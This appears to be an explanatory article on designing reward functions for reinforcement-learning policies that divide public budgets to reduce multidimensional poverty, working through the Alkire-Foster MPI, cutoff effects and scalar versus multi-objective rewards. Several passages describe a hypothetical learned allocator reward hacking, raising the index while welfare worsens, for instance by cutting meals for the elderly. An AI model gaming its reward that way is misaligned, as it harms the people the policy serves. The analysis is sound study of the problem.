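# Specifying Rewards for Reinforcement-Learning Policies That Allocate Public Resources Against Multidimensional Poverty

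## Poverty measures, allocation policies and reward functions

A person lives in multidimensional poverty when they lack several basic things at once, such as enough food, schooling and safe water. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and learns to favour the actions that bring the highest total. Before such a program can allocate public money to reduce poverty, someone has to decide how to set that number.

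Suppose a ministry uses a learned policy to divide its yearly budget among twenty districts and, within each district, among clinics, schools, water, electricity and housing. At the end of the year, the policy receives a single number as its reward, based on survey results. If one district has gained a clinic and lost a working well, whether the reward rises or falls depends on how the ministry weighs clinics against wells. The ministry has to weigh them because the policy has nothing else to learn from.

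Some governments already use a poverty index in their budget formulas. *How to Use National MPIs as a Policy Tool* (Hernández Licona, 2024) describes the formula in Bhutan's eleventh five-year plan (2013–2018), which gave population a weight of 35%, area 10%, transport costs 10% and the national poverty index 45%. By 2020 Mozambique was dividing money among its provinces based on population (70%) and multidimensional poverty (30%). Officials chose these weights, which stay fixed until officials change them. A learned policy would use the index differently, because it would be trained to find whatever allocations improve the index. Small features of the index's definition that hardly matter in Bhutan's formula can then determine where the money goes.

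### Poverty as a lack of capabilities

The case for measuring more than income owes most to the economist Amartya Sen. He introduced the concept of capability in a 1979 lecture at Stanford University, *Equality of What?*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. A capability is something that a person is really able to do or be, such as eating well enough or getting to work. Money and goods matter because of what people can do with them, and people can do different things with the same goods. Sen argues that a disabled person may need things that an able-bodied person does not, just to get around. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (1999) described poverty as "deprivation of basic capabilities rather than merely as lowness of incomes".

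*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) uses a bicycle to illustrate why the same resource can benefit people differently. A bicycle should let its owner travel faster than on foot, but it doesn't help if the owner cannot ride, law or custom forbids riding, or snow covers the road. Capability theorists call these circumstances conversion factors because they determine how far a person can turn a resource into something they can do. Two families with equal incomes may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

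Income also has practical drawbacks as a measure of poverty. Alkire, Foster and colleagues point out in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* that adding everything up in money requires a price for each thing, but markets for some things are missing or work badly; a family cannot buy a water main, for example. Income is slow to respond to policy as well. According to *Policy uses of the MPI*, from the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a new school programme may take years to affect earnings, while school attendance changes within the year. The two approaches also identify different people as poor. In Ghana's 2020 index, 26.34% of the population were poor by the multidimensional measure but not by the monetary one. That share depends on where Ghana set both poverty lines, but a ministry using only the monetary measure would have missed all of these people.

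Surveys can record what households have and what has happened to them, but not what people are able to do. For example, the best-known international index counts a bicycle as an asset whether or not anyone in the household can ride it.

### The Alkire-Foster method

That index is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, or MPI, which OPHI produces with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It uses a method developed by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. As of 2024, nearly forty countries had national indices.

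The method begins with a list of yes-or-no indicators, grouped into broad dimensions such as health. The data for all indicators must describe the same people, so that the designer can see which deprivations each person has at the same time. For each indicator, the designer sets a deprivation cutoff, the level below which a person counts as deprived. The value gᵢⱼ is 1 if person *i* is deprived in indicator *j* and 0 if not.

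Next come the weights. Each indicator has a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to one. A person's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators in which that person is deprived:

cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ gᵢⱼ

People then count as poor if their score is at or above a second threshold, the poverty cutoff *k*. The designer could set *k* so low that a single deprivation is enough, or at 1, so that only people deprived in every indicator qualify. Alkire and colleagues remark that the first rule often classifies a very large part of the population as poor and the second hardly anyone, which is why most users choose a cutoff in between. Hernández Licona reports that Viet Nam chooses on practical grounds, comparing several cutoffs and picking one that matches the number of poor households the budget can serve.

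Then comes censoring. The method replaces the score of everyone below *k* with zero, so the deprivations of people who are not poor drop out of the calculation altogether. Two figures summarise what remains. The headcount H is the share of the population that is poor. The intensity A is the average deprivation score among the poor. The index is their product:

MPI = H × A

Adding up the censored scores and dividing by the whole population gives the same result.

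UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) sets the poverty cutoff at 1/3 and gives each of three dimensions a third of the total weight. Health and education have two indicators each, with a weight of 1/6 per indicator. Standard of living has six indicators, each with a weight of 1/18.

| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | a member under 70 is undernourished | 1/6 |
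| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no member old enough has completed six years | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a school-age child is out of school before finishing class 8 | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Sanitation | its toilet is unimproved or shared | 1/18 |
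| Standard of living | Drinking water | no improved source lies within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Housing | floor, walls or roof are of inadequate material | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel | it burns dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Assets | it has no car or truck and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone and a bicycle | 1/18 |

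UNDP's latest release, *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), keeps the weights at 1/6 for each of the four health and education indicators and 1/18 each for cooking fuel, sanitation and drinking water. The poverty cutoff also remains one third, according to the press statement, UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). By this measure, 1.2 billion people are poor, or 18.9% of the population of the 108 countries covered.

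A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a survey reaches four people, each from a different household.

Ana has no deprivations, so her score is 0. Ben scores 1/6 because a child in his household is out of school. Someone in Chitra's household is undernourished (1/6), and the household has no electricity, shares a latrine with neighbours and cooks with wood (3/18), so her score is exactly 1/3. Dawit's household is deprived in all four health and education indicators (4/6) and in four of the six living-standard indicators (4/18), so his score is 8/9.

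With *k* at 1/3, Chitra and Dawit are poor. H is 2/4, or 0.5. A is the average of 1/3 and 8/9, which is 0.611. The MPI is 0.5 × 0.611 = 0.306.

Ben and Dawit each live with a child who is out of school, but the MPI counts only Dawit's deprivation, so it would still be 0.306 if Ben's child returned to class. Connecting Dawit's house to the grid would lower his score to 5/6 and the MPI to 0.292, while a plain headcount ratio would stay at 0.5 because the number of poor people would not change. The MPI falls whenever a poor person stops being deprived in an indicator, a property Alkire and colleagues call dimensional monotonicity.

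The national Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) is the population-weighted average of the district MPIs, so a ministry can trace any change to particular districts. The index also breaks down by indicator, so the ministry can relate a change to particular services.

The yes-or-no indicators do not measure how severe a deprivation is. A forty-minute walk for water counts the same as a three-hour walk, so shortening the longer walk to one hour does not change the index. Some of Alkire and Foster's measures do account for depth, but they need data on a true numerical scale, which many indicators do not have. The weights are also easy to misread. One child out of school counts as much as three missing household amenities, but the weights apply only when somebody crosses a cutoff, so they do not set an exchange rate between, for instance, an extra year of schooling and an extra hour of electricity.

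Economists still disagree about how to design multidimensional poverty measures. In *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, Permanyer and Riffe object that counting deprivations does not account for interactions between them. One World Bank index gives a third of the weight to income alone.

### The ministry's problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually formulate a problem as a Markov decision process, which describes how situations and decisions follow one another over time. Aguilera and colleagues propose such a model for homelessness in Barcelona, in which the decision-maker is a person without a home and the rewards come from that person's needs and values. In the budget problem, the decision-maker is the ministry, and the situations, decisions and rewards are different.

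The state is everything the ministry knows when it decides, including the deprivation rates in each district, the population, the existing clinics and schools, and the money available. These data can be detailed. Angola, for example, estimates a version of the index for each of its 164 municipalities, with values from 0.029 in Luanda to 0.753 in Curoca.

The action is the split of the budget. With twenty districts and five services, that means a hundred shares that add up to one.

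The transition is the step from this year's state to next year's, given the split. P(s′|s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Conversion factors affect this probability. A clinic does more in a district with nurses and a passable road than in one without them, but a poverty index doesn't measure this. Hernández Licona relays UNICEF's warning that such measures may reveal a gap in health or education without showing whether it comes from too little money, poor services, discrimination or bad planning. An extra dollar may not do the most good where the MPI is highest, so a policy has to learn where it does from experience or a simulator.

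A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Bhutan's formula is a policy in this sense, programmed by people. The word "allocator" covers both programmed and learned policies.

The reward is the number that arrives after each action, and the return is the total that training tries to make as large as possible. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

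G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

People often confuse reward with return, but the difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the MPI starts at 0.30 and the ministry is comparing two three-year plans. The fast plan lowers the index to 0.20 in the first year and holds it there. The slow plan leaves it at 0.30 for two years, then lowers it to 0.18 in the third. If the reward is each year's fall in the MPI, the undiscounted returns are 0.10 for the fast plan and 0.12 for the slow plan, so the slow plan wins. If the reward is instead minus the MPI at the end of each year, the undiscounted returns are −0.60 and −0.78, and the fast plan wins. Both rewards use the same index, but only the second counts the slow plan's two extra years of higher poverty.

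The measured number of poor people also changes for reasons unrelated to the budget. On a like-for-like basis, the 2026 global total was 51.5 million higher than the previous one. Updated population estimates for 95 countries with no new survey accounted for 15.8 million of that rise. An allocator whose reward depended on the number of poor people could lose reward in such a year, however it spent the money.

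### The true objective and the proxy reward

The true objective is what the public, or the designer, wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the measurable substitute that the ministry uses for training. If Sen is right, the true objective concerns what people are able to do and be, so every deprivation index is a proxy, however carefully built.

A proxy may leave out something people want (omission) or give the right goals the wrong weights (misweighting). For example, the global MPI omits employment, which Angola and Viet Nam include in their national indices. Some gaps are harder to see because they come from the rules for missing data. The global index measures nutrition only for household members under 70, and UNDP assumes that a household with no one eligible for measurement is not deprived. Two hungry 75-year-olds who live together with no one else are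 therefore counted as adequately fed. This convention is sensible for comparing a hundred countries, but an allocator trained on the index would gain no reward for feeding them.

Costa Rica shows how easily the proxy can replace the objective. In May 2016 a presidential directive required officials in the social ministries to use the national MPI as the official measure for allocating resources. OPHI credits the decision with a faster fall in the MPI afterwards. That may well be right, although OPHI doesn't compare Costa Rica with a country that made no such change. But the evidence of success is the same index that officials had just been told to use, and it would look much the same if they had learned to improve the index while neglecting whatever it leaves out. Distinguishing that from a broader improvement in welfare requires a measure that officials didn't use to allocate resources.

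Reward hacking occurs when the allocator raises the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. Suppose the learned policy cancels meals for old people who live alone and spends the money on electricity connections for poor households. The MPI falls and the reward rises, but if the public cares more about the hunger than about the electric light, the country is worse off. This can happen even when every figure in the survey is correct, because the fault lies in the reward that the allocator was trained to raise.

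Gaming by people is a separate problem, in which households or officials change their behaviour or their reports to get a better decision from the allocator. Suppose a family has a child out of school, no electricity and a wood stove. Its score is 5/18, just below the cutoff of 1/3. It owns a radio and a bicycle. If the family leaves the bicycle at a cousin's house during the interview, it appears to own only one of the listed assets. It is then counted as deprived in assets, which raises its score to 6/18 and classifies it as poor. Whether anyone would bother depends on what the score is used to decide. Most national indices come from sample surveys, which OPHI considers unsuitable for identifying individual poor households. Viet Nam is a partial exception. It keeps a separate list of poor households, begun with a census of all 25 million households in 2015, and those on the list receive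 free health care and exemption from school fees.

The two problems call for different remedies. Even if a ministry verified every bicycle in the country, its allocator would still ignore the hungry couple aged seventy-five. The ministry could also still receive false reports after writing a reward that perfectly captured the public's wishes. People can game allocations without machine learning too, since a fixed formula such as Mozambique's gives a province a reason to look poor.

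Several kinds of research provide evidence on both problems, and some are more relevant to the ministry's case than others. Mathematical results hold for any allocator that meets their assumptions, but a real ministry may not meet them. In policy simulators, researchers can train an allocator on a deliberately faulty reward and measure the damage exactly, because they wrote the true objective. However, the closest experiments concern pandemics, not poverty. Simulations based on household surveys and spending records are closer in subject, but they usually assume the effect of a given sum of money, and many use optimisers that do not learn. Only field studies show how real families and officials respond, mostly to fixed scores used to decide who receives a cash transfer. Researchers have also asked people how much each dimension matters to them. The answers could supply the weights if people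 agree and if their answers do not depend on how the question is worded.

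## What a policy does when a poverty index is its reward

A policy trained on a poverty index learns to put money wherever a dollar lowers the index most. In *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, Bourguignon and Fields (1990) studied how a government should divide a fixed sum among poor people if its only aim is to lower a given measure of income poverty. They found that changing the measure can move the whole budget from the poorest people to those just below the poverty line.

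### Income alone

Their set-up is deliberately simple. The government knows everyone's income, can give any amount to any person and cannot take money away. Most of the measures they compare belong to one family, named after the economists Foster, Greer and Thorbecke:

P_α = (1/n) Σᵢ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

Here n is the population, z is the poverty line and yᵢ is the income of person *i*. The sum covers only people below the line. When α is 0, every poor person adds the same amount and the measure is the headcount ratio. When α is 1, it is the poverty gap, the average shortfall as a share of the line. When α is 2, it is the squared gap, which gives extra weight to large shortfalls.

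The World Bank book *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example in which four poor people have incomes of $80, $100, $800 and $1,000, and the poverty line is $1,100. Ending their poverty would cost $2,420, but the policy-maker has only $1,000.

If the goal is a low headcount, the best plan gives $100 to the person on $1,000 and $300 to the person on $800, which halves the number of poor people. The remaining $600 cannot lift anyone else over the line, so the policy-maker has no incentive to spend it. If the goal is a low squared gap, the best plan spends $20 to bring the poorest person up to $100, then $980 to bring the two poorest up to $590 each. With the poverty gap, every split of the $1,000 does equally well as long as nobody ends up above the line, so two training runs could produce opposite allocations with the same return.

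Bourguignon and Fields prove that this pattern does not depend on the particular incomes. They also show that the best plan can be a mixture under an index of Amartya Sen's that combines the headcount, the average shortfall and inequality among the poor. In one of their examples, the poverty line is $20, one poor person has $19.90, eight have $10 and one has 10 cents. With $10.10 to spend, the best plan uses 10 cents to lift the first person over the line and the rest to help those at the bottom.

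A later paper by Fields and Bourguignon, *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers* (1997), explains why it can be best to split a budget between people near the poverty line and the poorest. It studies measures that jump at the line, so that being poor at all carries a fixed loss, plus a further loss that grows with the depth of poverty. They defend the jump with Adam Smith's remark that a labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone who can almost afford the shirt still feels the full shame. With such a measure, if some people are very close to the line, a small budget should go entirely to them. Once the budget passes a critical size, part of it should go to the poorest.

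All of this assumes that the government knows everyone's income. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, drop that assumption and treat the choice of transfers as a statistical learning problem, using household surveys from 23 countries. They estimate that cutting the poverty rate there from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year, 5.5 times the amount by which the poverty gap would shrink.

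### The jump at the poverty cutoff

The MPI also jumps at the poverty cutoff *k*. In the earlier example, Ana has a deprivation score of 0, Ben 1/6, Chitra 1/3 and Dawit 8/9. With a cutoff of 1/3, the MPI is 0.306. Suppose the ministry can give one household a clean stove, which removes a deprivation worth 1/18.

If Chitra's household gets the stove, her score falls from 6/18 to 5/18, which is below the cutoff, so censoring replaces it with zero. The MPI falls by a quarter of 1/3, or 0.083. If Dawit's household gets it, the MPI falls by only a quarter of 1/18, or 0.014, just as it did with the electricity connection. The stove therefore earns six times as much reward if it goes to Chitra's household instead of Dawit's, while getting Ben's child back into school still earns nothing.

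As Hernández Licona stresses, the MPI falls whenever any poor person's deprivation ends. But training pushes an allocator towards the largest falls, which come from ending deprivations among people at the poverty cutoff.

The stove accounts for only one of the six eighteenths that disappear from Chitra's score. The other five come from an undernourished family member (three), the lack of electricity (one) and a shared latrine (one), and those problems remain even though the index no longer counts them. Fixing any one of her household's four deprivations would lower the MPI by the same 0.083, so the indicator weights make no difference here. An allocator would therefore learn to buy the cheapest remedy. If that is the stove, feeding the hungry family member afterwards adds no reward, although the index gives hunger three times the weight of cooking fuel.

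The linen-shirt argument could perhaps justify this if being multidimensionally poor were a distinct harm, over and above the separate deprivations. But Fields and Bourguignon leave the size of the fixed loss for the observer to set, whereas the MPI's designers set it only indirectly, through the cutoff and the weights. Fields and Bourguignon's model also sends part of a larger budget to the poorest, because the loss grows faster the poorer someone is. In the MPI, every eighteenth of the deprivation score above the cutoff counts the same.

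The jump also creates an incentive to prevent poverty, but only among people just below the poverty cutoff. If someone with a deprivation score of 5/18 loses access to clean water, the MPI in this group of four rises by 0.083. An allocator that plans several years ahead could earn reward by protecting that person's water supply if its transition model predicts the loss.

Duclos, Tiberti and Araar (2013), in *Multidimensional Poverty Targeting*, found a similar effect in survey data. They looked at young children in South Africa in 1993 who were below the poverty lines for both household consumption and height for age, and asked which of eighteen population groups should receive a small cash transfer first. Metropolitan Eastern Cape ranked behind most other groups when the goal was to reduce the number of such children, but ahead of sixteen of the other seventeen when the goal also reflected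 how far the children were below the two lines. Consumption poverty was very common there, but hardly anyone was close to the consumption line, so a small transfer would have moved few children across it.

A simulation for Bolivia seems to point the other way, but it did not test a rule that starts with households just above the cutoff. In *Who Should Be Served First?*, Rios and Nogales study a small annual grant that goes to every pupil in the public schools. They fix the number of children whom the grant keeps in class or out of work, and vary which children those are. A national MPI fell most when these successes went first to children in severely deprived households. However, the main comparison was with successes spread at random over all pupils, many of whom are not poor and so cannot affect the index. Fixing the number of successes also assumes that a success costs the same in every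 home.

### How costs change the ranking

An allocator with a limited budget has to compare reductions in the index per dollar. The costs below are invented.

| Spending | Cost | Fall in MPI | Fall per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stove for Chitra's household | $100 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Food for the undernourished person in Chitra's household | $150 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Return to school for the child in Dawit's household | $100 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
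| Clean stove for Dawit's household | $100 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Return to school for the child in Ben's household | $100 | 0 | 0 |

With these costs, Chitra's stove comes first. If a landslide closed the road to her village and added $250 to every delivery, the stove would cost $350 and yield a reward of 0.024 per $100, so the child in Dawit's household would move to the top. Dawit's own stove would overtake Chitra's only if hers cost more than six times as much as his. The policy therefore has a strong but not absolute bias towards people near the cutoff, and remote or expensive districts can lose out even when many of their people are near it.

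The reward also depends on household size. The MPI counts people, but a stove serves a whole household, so a stove for a household of eight yields twice the reward of the same stove for a household of four.

Cheap items can distort the ranking further. If a household's only asset is a telephone, a ten-dollar radio ends its deprivation in assets. Had Chitra's household been deprived in assets instead of cooking fuel, that radio would have been enough for the index to stop counting it as poor. An official reading the MPI in an annual report would probably never think of giving radios to the households with scores of exactly 1/3, but a policy trained on the MPI would be likely to learn to do so if its simulator included radios.

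### Depth, quality and past events

Each yes-or-no indicator counts people who fall short of a cutoff, just as a poverty headcount does, so it also creates an incentive to help those closest to the cutoff. Suppose one poor household's trip for water takes 35 minutes, another's takes three hours, and the limit is 30 minutes. If moving a tap to bring the first household within the limit costs less than drilling a well for the second, an allocator moves the tap and does nothing for the second household.

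The indicators are also insensitive to quality. A child counts as attending school whether or not the school has a competent teacher. Rios and Nogales acknowledge that their two education indicators miss quality but regard them as the best available. An allocator could raise its reward by enrolling children in overcrowded classes where they learn little.

Measures of depth need a numerical scale with meaningful distances, and *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2019) explains why indicators often lack one. Cooking fuels such as dung, wood and charcoal have no natural distances between them. Even years of schooling may be misleading, because the first year and the sixth need not be worth the same. It is reasonable to avoid inventing such numbers for a published statistic, but a reward function always assigns some value to a partial improvement, and with yes-or-no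 indicators that value is zero.

Some indicators record things that have already happened. A household counts as deprived in child mortality for five years after a child dies, and no spending can change that. Dawit's household has lost a child, and none of its members has completed six years of school. Those two deprivations add up to 1/3, which is enough to count as poor. Until one of them ends, Dawit will stay poor by the index even if the ministry fixes everything else, so helping him cannot earn the large reward for crossing the cutoff.

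A second death in a household does not raise the household's score; it only delays when the deprivation lapses. An allocator would therefore have less reason to protect the remaining children in a family that has just lost one, even though they may well be in the greatest danger.

The form of the reward can make this worse. If the ministry rewards each year's fall in the MPI, a child's death in the second year raises the index but stops counting before the tenth year, so it does not change the undiscounted ten-year return. If the reward is minus the MPI, each year that the death counts lowers the return. The Bolivian index has a similar indicator, which records births in the previous five years that no doctor or nurse attended.

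### Deprivations that make each other worse

The MPI adds up deprivations, so for people above the cutoff, hunger counts the same whether or not they also lack schooling and clean water. Permanyer and Riffe's objection to counting applies here, but it covers two kinds of interaction, which have different consequences for a learned policy.

One kind is causal. A hungry child may learn less, so feeding the child can also improve schooling. This effect belongs in the transition from one year to the next, and an allocator can learn it from experience or from a simulator that includes it. Duclos and colleagues estimate one such effect, that of household consumption on children's height. When they added it to their calculations for Viet Nam, the Central Highlands no longer clearly ranked ahead of the cities of the Red River Delta as the place to send cash first. Their estimate comes from a regression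 on a single survey, so part of it may reflect other differences between richer and poorer families.

The other kind concerns how bad a combination is. People may judge that being hungry and out of school at once is worse than the sum of the two separate harms. An allocator cannot learn this from experience with budgets, because it is a value judgement and the reward is the allocator's only information about value. If the public holds that view, the designer has to write it into the formula.

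### Giving more weight to the most deprived

Alkire and Foster offer a formula that does so. They raise each poor person's deprivation score to a power γ before averaging over the whole population:

M_γ = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ^γ

The sum covers only people with scores at or above *k*. It is the headcount ratio when γ is 0 and the MPI when γ is 1. When γ is 2, it is called the squared count, which gives a deprivation more weight if the person already has many. The measure needs only yes-or-no data.

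The next table applies different versions to the four people. It shows how much each measure falls when Ben's child returns to school and when Chitra or Dawit loses one deprivation with a weight of 1/18.

| Reward based on | Ben | Chitra | Dawit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount (γ = 0) | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| MPI (γ = 1) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.014 |
| Squared count (γ = 2) | 0 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Cubed count (γ = 3) | 0 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
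| Average score without a poverty cutoff | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Average squared score without a poverty cutoff | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

Squaring removes most of Chitra's advantage, but she still comes out slightly ahead because the jump at the cutoff only shrinks from 1/3 to 1/9. To put Dawit first for the same stove, the designer has to choose a higher power or drop the cutoff. Dropping the cutoff also gives the allocator some reward for helping Ben. But the ministry then loses the focus on people with several deprivations that the cutoff was meant to provide, unless it also squares the scores.

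Alkire and Foster's impossibility theorem shows that a poverty index cannot satisfy both dimensional breakdown and dimensional transfer, two properties that a ministry might want. Dimensional breakdown means that, once the poor have been identified, the index is a weighted sum of separate parts, one for each indicator. Dimensional transfer makes the index sensitive to inequality. It requires the index to fall when a deprivation passes from one poor person to another who was better off in every respect in which they differed, provided that the first person still has some deprivation that the second lacks.

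Suppose Dawit lacks everything Chitra lacks, as well as decent housing. If he gains decent housing and she loses it, his score falls from 16/18 to 15/18 and hers rises from 6/18 to 7/18. The MPI stays the same because the two scores still add up to 22/18, but the squared count falls from 0.225 to 0.211.

The two properties conflict because this exchange only moves the housing deprivation from one poor person to another. The number of poor people deprived in each indicator stays the same, so an index that adds up separate indicator totals cannot fall. For an index to fall, it must depend on what else each person lacks, and then it cannot be split into separate indicator totals.

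In *Dimensional and Distributional Contributions to Multidimensional Poverty*, Alkire and Foster (2016) recommend keeping the MPI as the main measure and publishing the squared count alongside it, because policy analysis depends so much on the breakdown by indicator. This is sensible advice for a statistical office, but an allocator in training has less need of the breakdown because it receives only the total. Its supervisors do need to see which services account for a rise in reward, but the ministry could train the allocator on the squared count and still report the ordinary breakdown to them.

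Some breakdown of the squared count by indicator is still possible. Alkire and Foster derive one from the Shapley value, a method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each indicator's contribution is its weight, times the share of people who are poor and deprived in it, times the average deprivation score of those people. An indicator therefore contributes more if the poor people deprived in it are also deprived in many others.

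Rewards of this kind make measurement errors more harmful. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) studies cash transfers that aim to minimize the squared distance between incomes and the poverty line. If the government treats predicted incomes as exact, much of the money goes to households whose predicted shortfalls are large partly because of prediction error. In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, a rule that accounted for this error reached about 1.8 times as many poor people on the same budget. The study covers only income, but an allocator rewarded for helping people with extreme deprivation scores could have the same problem if some of those scores are wrong.

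### One index or separate indicators

Some economists object to using a single index. When the global MPI appeared in 2010, Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research department, argued against it on Oxfam's *From Poverty to Power* blog (Ravallion 2010, *Guest Blog*). He accepted that poverty has many dimensions but saw no good reason to add them up. Market prices let economists add up food and clothing, but nothing comparable exists for weighing a child's life against a floor. The MPI's weights implied that a child's death was as bad as a dirt floor, a wood stove and a lack of basic assets combined. He wrote that governments sometimes have to make such judgements, but that they should make them openly, for the decision at hand, rather than bury them in an index.

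This objection becomes stronger when the index is a reward, because a trained allocator acts on the weights, whereas a reader of a poverty report can disagree with them and look at child mortality separately. Floors, stoves and radios are cheap and their effects are certain, while preventing a child's death may be expensive and its success hard to predict. An allocator that gets equal credit for both will tend to buy the household goods.

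Ravallion also objected that the MPI requires every indicator for the same household, so they all have to come from one survey, even when other sources have better data. He expected its living-standard indicators to respond poorly to economic downturns. A reward based on the MPI would have both problems. If a recession halves a family's income but leaves its floor and toilet as they were, an allocator may get almost no extra reward for supporting the family through the crisis.

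Another of Ravallion's arguments applies less well to learned policies. In his later paper, quoted by Duclos and colleagues, he writes that a government should allocate by the components of poverty and not by the total. Suppose people in the north lack income while people in the south lack clinics. A ministry that sends both cash and clinics wherever the MPI is high will waste some of each. A learned policy can avoid this waste because its state can include each deprivation rate separately, with the index used only as the reward. It can learn to build clinics in the south because that is where clinics lower the index. Duclos and colleagues reach a related conclusion for programmed rules, which is that even a government that aims to reduce a multidimensional index should not simply send money where the index is highest.

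Alkire, Foster and María Emma Santos replied to Ravallion that separate indicators cannot identify who is poor. For example, two villages might each have ten people, assessed on ten indicators. In the first village, each person is deprived in a different indicator. In the second, one person is deprived in all ten and the others in none. A dashboard, which lists the deprivation rate for each indicator, would show 10% for every indicator in both villages. *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, which compares measurement approaches using ten indicators in 101 developing countries, makes the same criticism of dashboards. It also finds that counting everyone with at least one deprivation as poor produces a very high poverty rate.

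The MPI comes with figures for every indicator and region, so its defenders can add that users do not have to choose between the index and the detailed figures. This answers the objection for people who read those figures, but not for an allocator whose reward is the headline number, because the other figures do not affect its reward.

Ravallion's alternative is also hard to use as a reward. *On multidimensional indices of poverty* asks whether any single index can be sufficient for assessing poverty. A ministry that thinks none can is free to publish ten numbers, but to train an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy it has to combine them into one. The simplest way is to multiply each deprivation rate by a weight and add up the results. This gives the average deprivation score of the whole population, which is the MPI without a poverty cutoff. This reward would give the allocator credit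 for returning Ben's child to school and would no longer give Chitra's stove priority over Dawit's. However, it would be the same in the two villages, and someone would still have to choose the weights, including how many stoves count as much as a child's life.

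## Whether one number can carry several goals over time

If the ministry has settled its weights, including how many stoves count as much as a child's life, it can turn each year's survey into one number. But an allocator works over many years, and training maximizes only the sum of the yearly numbers. Researchers disagree about whether such a sum can express everything a designer might want.

### The dispute over scalar reward

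A scalar is a single number, while a vector is a list of numbers, such as one for health and one for schooling. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that a program could develop perception, language, social skills and the other abilities people associate with intelligence just by maximising a scalar reward in a rich environment. They mention in passing that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They distinguish their proposal from co-author Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The ministry's problem depends on the reward hypothesis, because an allocator could be very good at maximising its reward and still have the wrong goal.

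Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations miss some of the trade-offs a designer might want. They also argue that a program can adapt almost immediately to new priorities if it has learned about each objective separately, but has no basis for adapting if it has only received the combined reward. They point out that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods built for several rewards also work for one.

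The argument about changing priorities matters in practice to a ministry, however the mathematical question is settled. A new government may care more about schooling than the last one did, and officials who had kept separate figures for each goal would not have to start again.

### Three policies and a coin toss

Suppose the ministry can choose among three policies. Over ten years, the first gains 10 points in health and none in schooling, the second gains none in health and 10 in schooling, and the third gains 4 in each. Any policy that gains more than another in one dimension gains less in the other, so all three are Pareto optimal.

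Linear scalarisation gives health a weight *w* and schooling a weight 1 − *w*. A policy that gains 10 in health alone then scores 10*w*, one that gains 10 in schooling alone scores 10(1 − *w*), and a balanced policy that gains 4 in each scores 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the balanced policy never scores highest, even though it does the most for the dimension that gains least. If it gained 6 in each dimension, it would score highest for any health weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

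A non-linear formula can select the balanced policy, (4, 4), by scoring each policy on the smaller of its two gains or on their product. The balanced policy scores 4 on the first measure and 16 on the second, while the other policies score 0 on both. In the doctoral thesis *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke (2026) notes that researchers often assume linear preferences for convenience, although travellers, farmers and water managers have shown non-linear preferences in studies.

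However, the ministry could also toss a coin at the start and follow the health policy on heads and the schooling policy on tails. The average gains are then (5, 5), which are higher than (4, 4) in both dimensions.

| Policy | Average gains (health, schooling) | Smaller of the average gains | Average of the smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Schooling only | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
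| Balanced | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is the best policy if the ministry judges fairness on average gains. If it scores the fairness of each outcome and averages the scores, the coin toss is as bad as the lopsided policies, because one dimension always gains nothing. The two methods agree for any linear formula but generally differ for non-linear ones.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, suggest judging a policy by the outcome of each run when a single run matters most, and by its average outcome when it runs many times and its rewards build up. A country carries out its ten-year plan only once, which favours judging the outcome of that run. If each of the twenty districts tossed its own coin, the national gains would probably be fairly even, but every district would still have clinics without schools or schools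 without clinics. Alternating between the two policies each year would deliver an actual (5, 5) only if a programme that stops every other year still produced half its gains, which is doubtful for anything that relies on trained staff.

A weighted sum cannot guarantee the coin toss, even if a ministry wants it. With equal weights, the coin toss and both lopsided policies all score 5, so training could settle on any of them. With unequal weights, one of the lopsided policies scores highest. Röpke adds that people often prefer policies without deliberate randomness, for reasons of safety, accountability or interpretability. Among those policies, the only balanced options can be ones like (4, 4), which no weights select.

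### What a step-by-step reward can express

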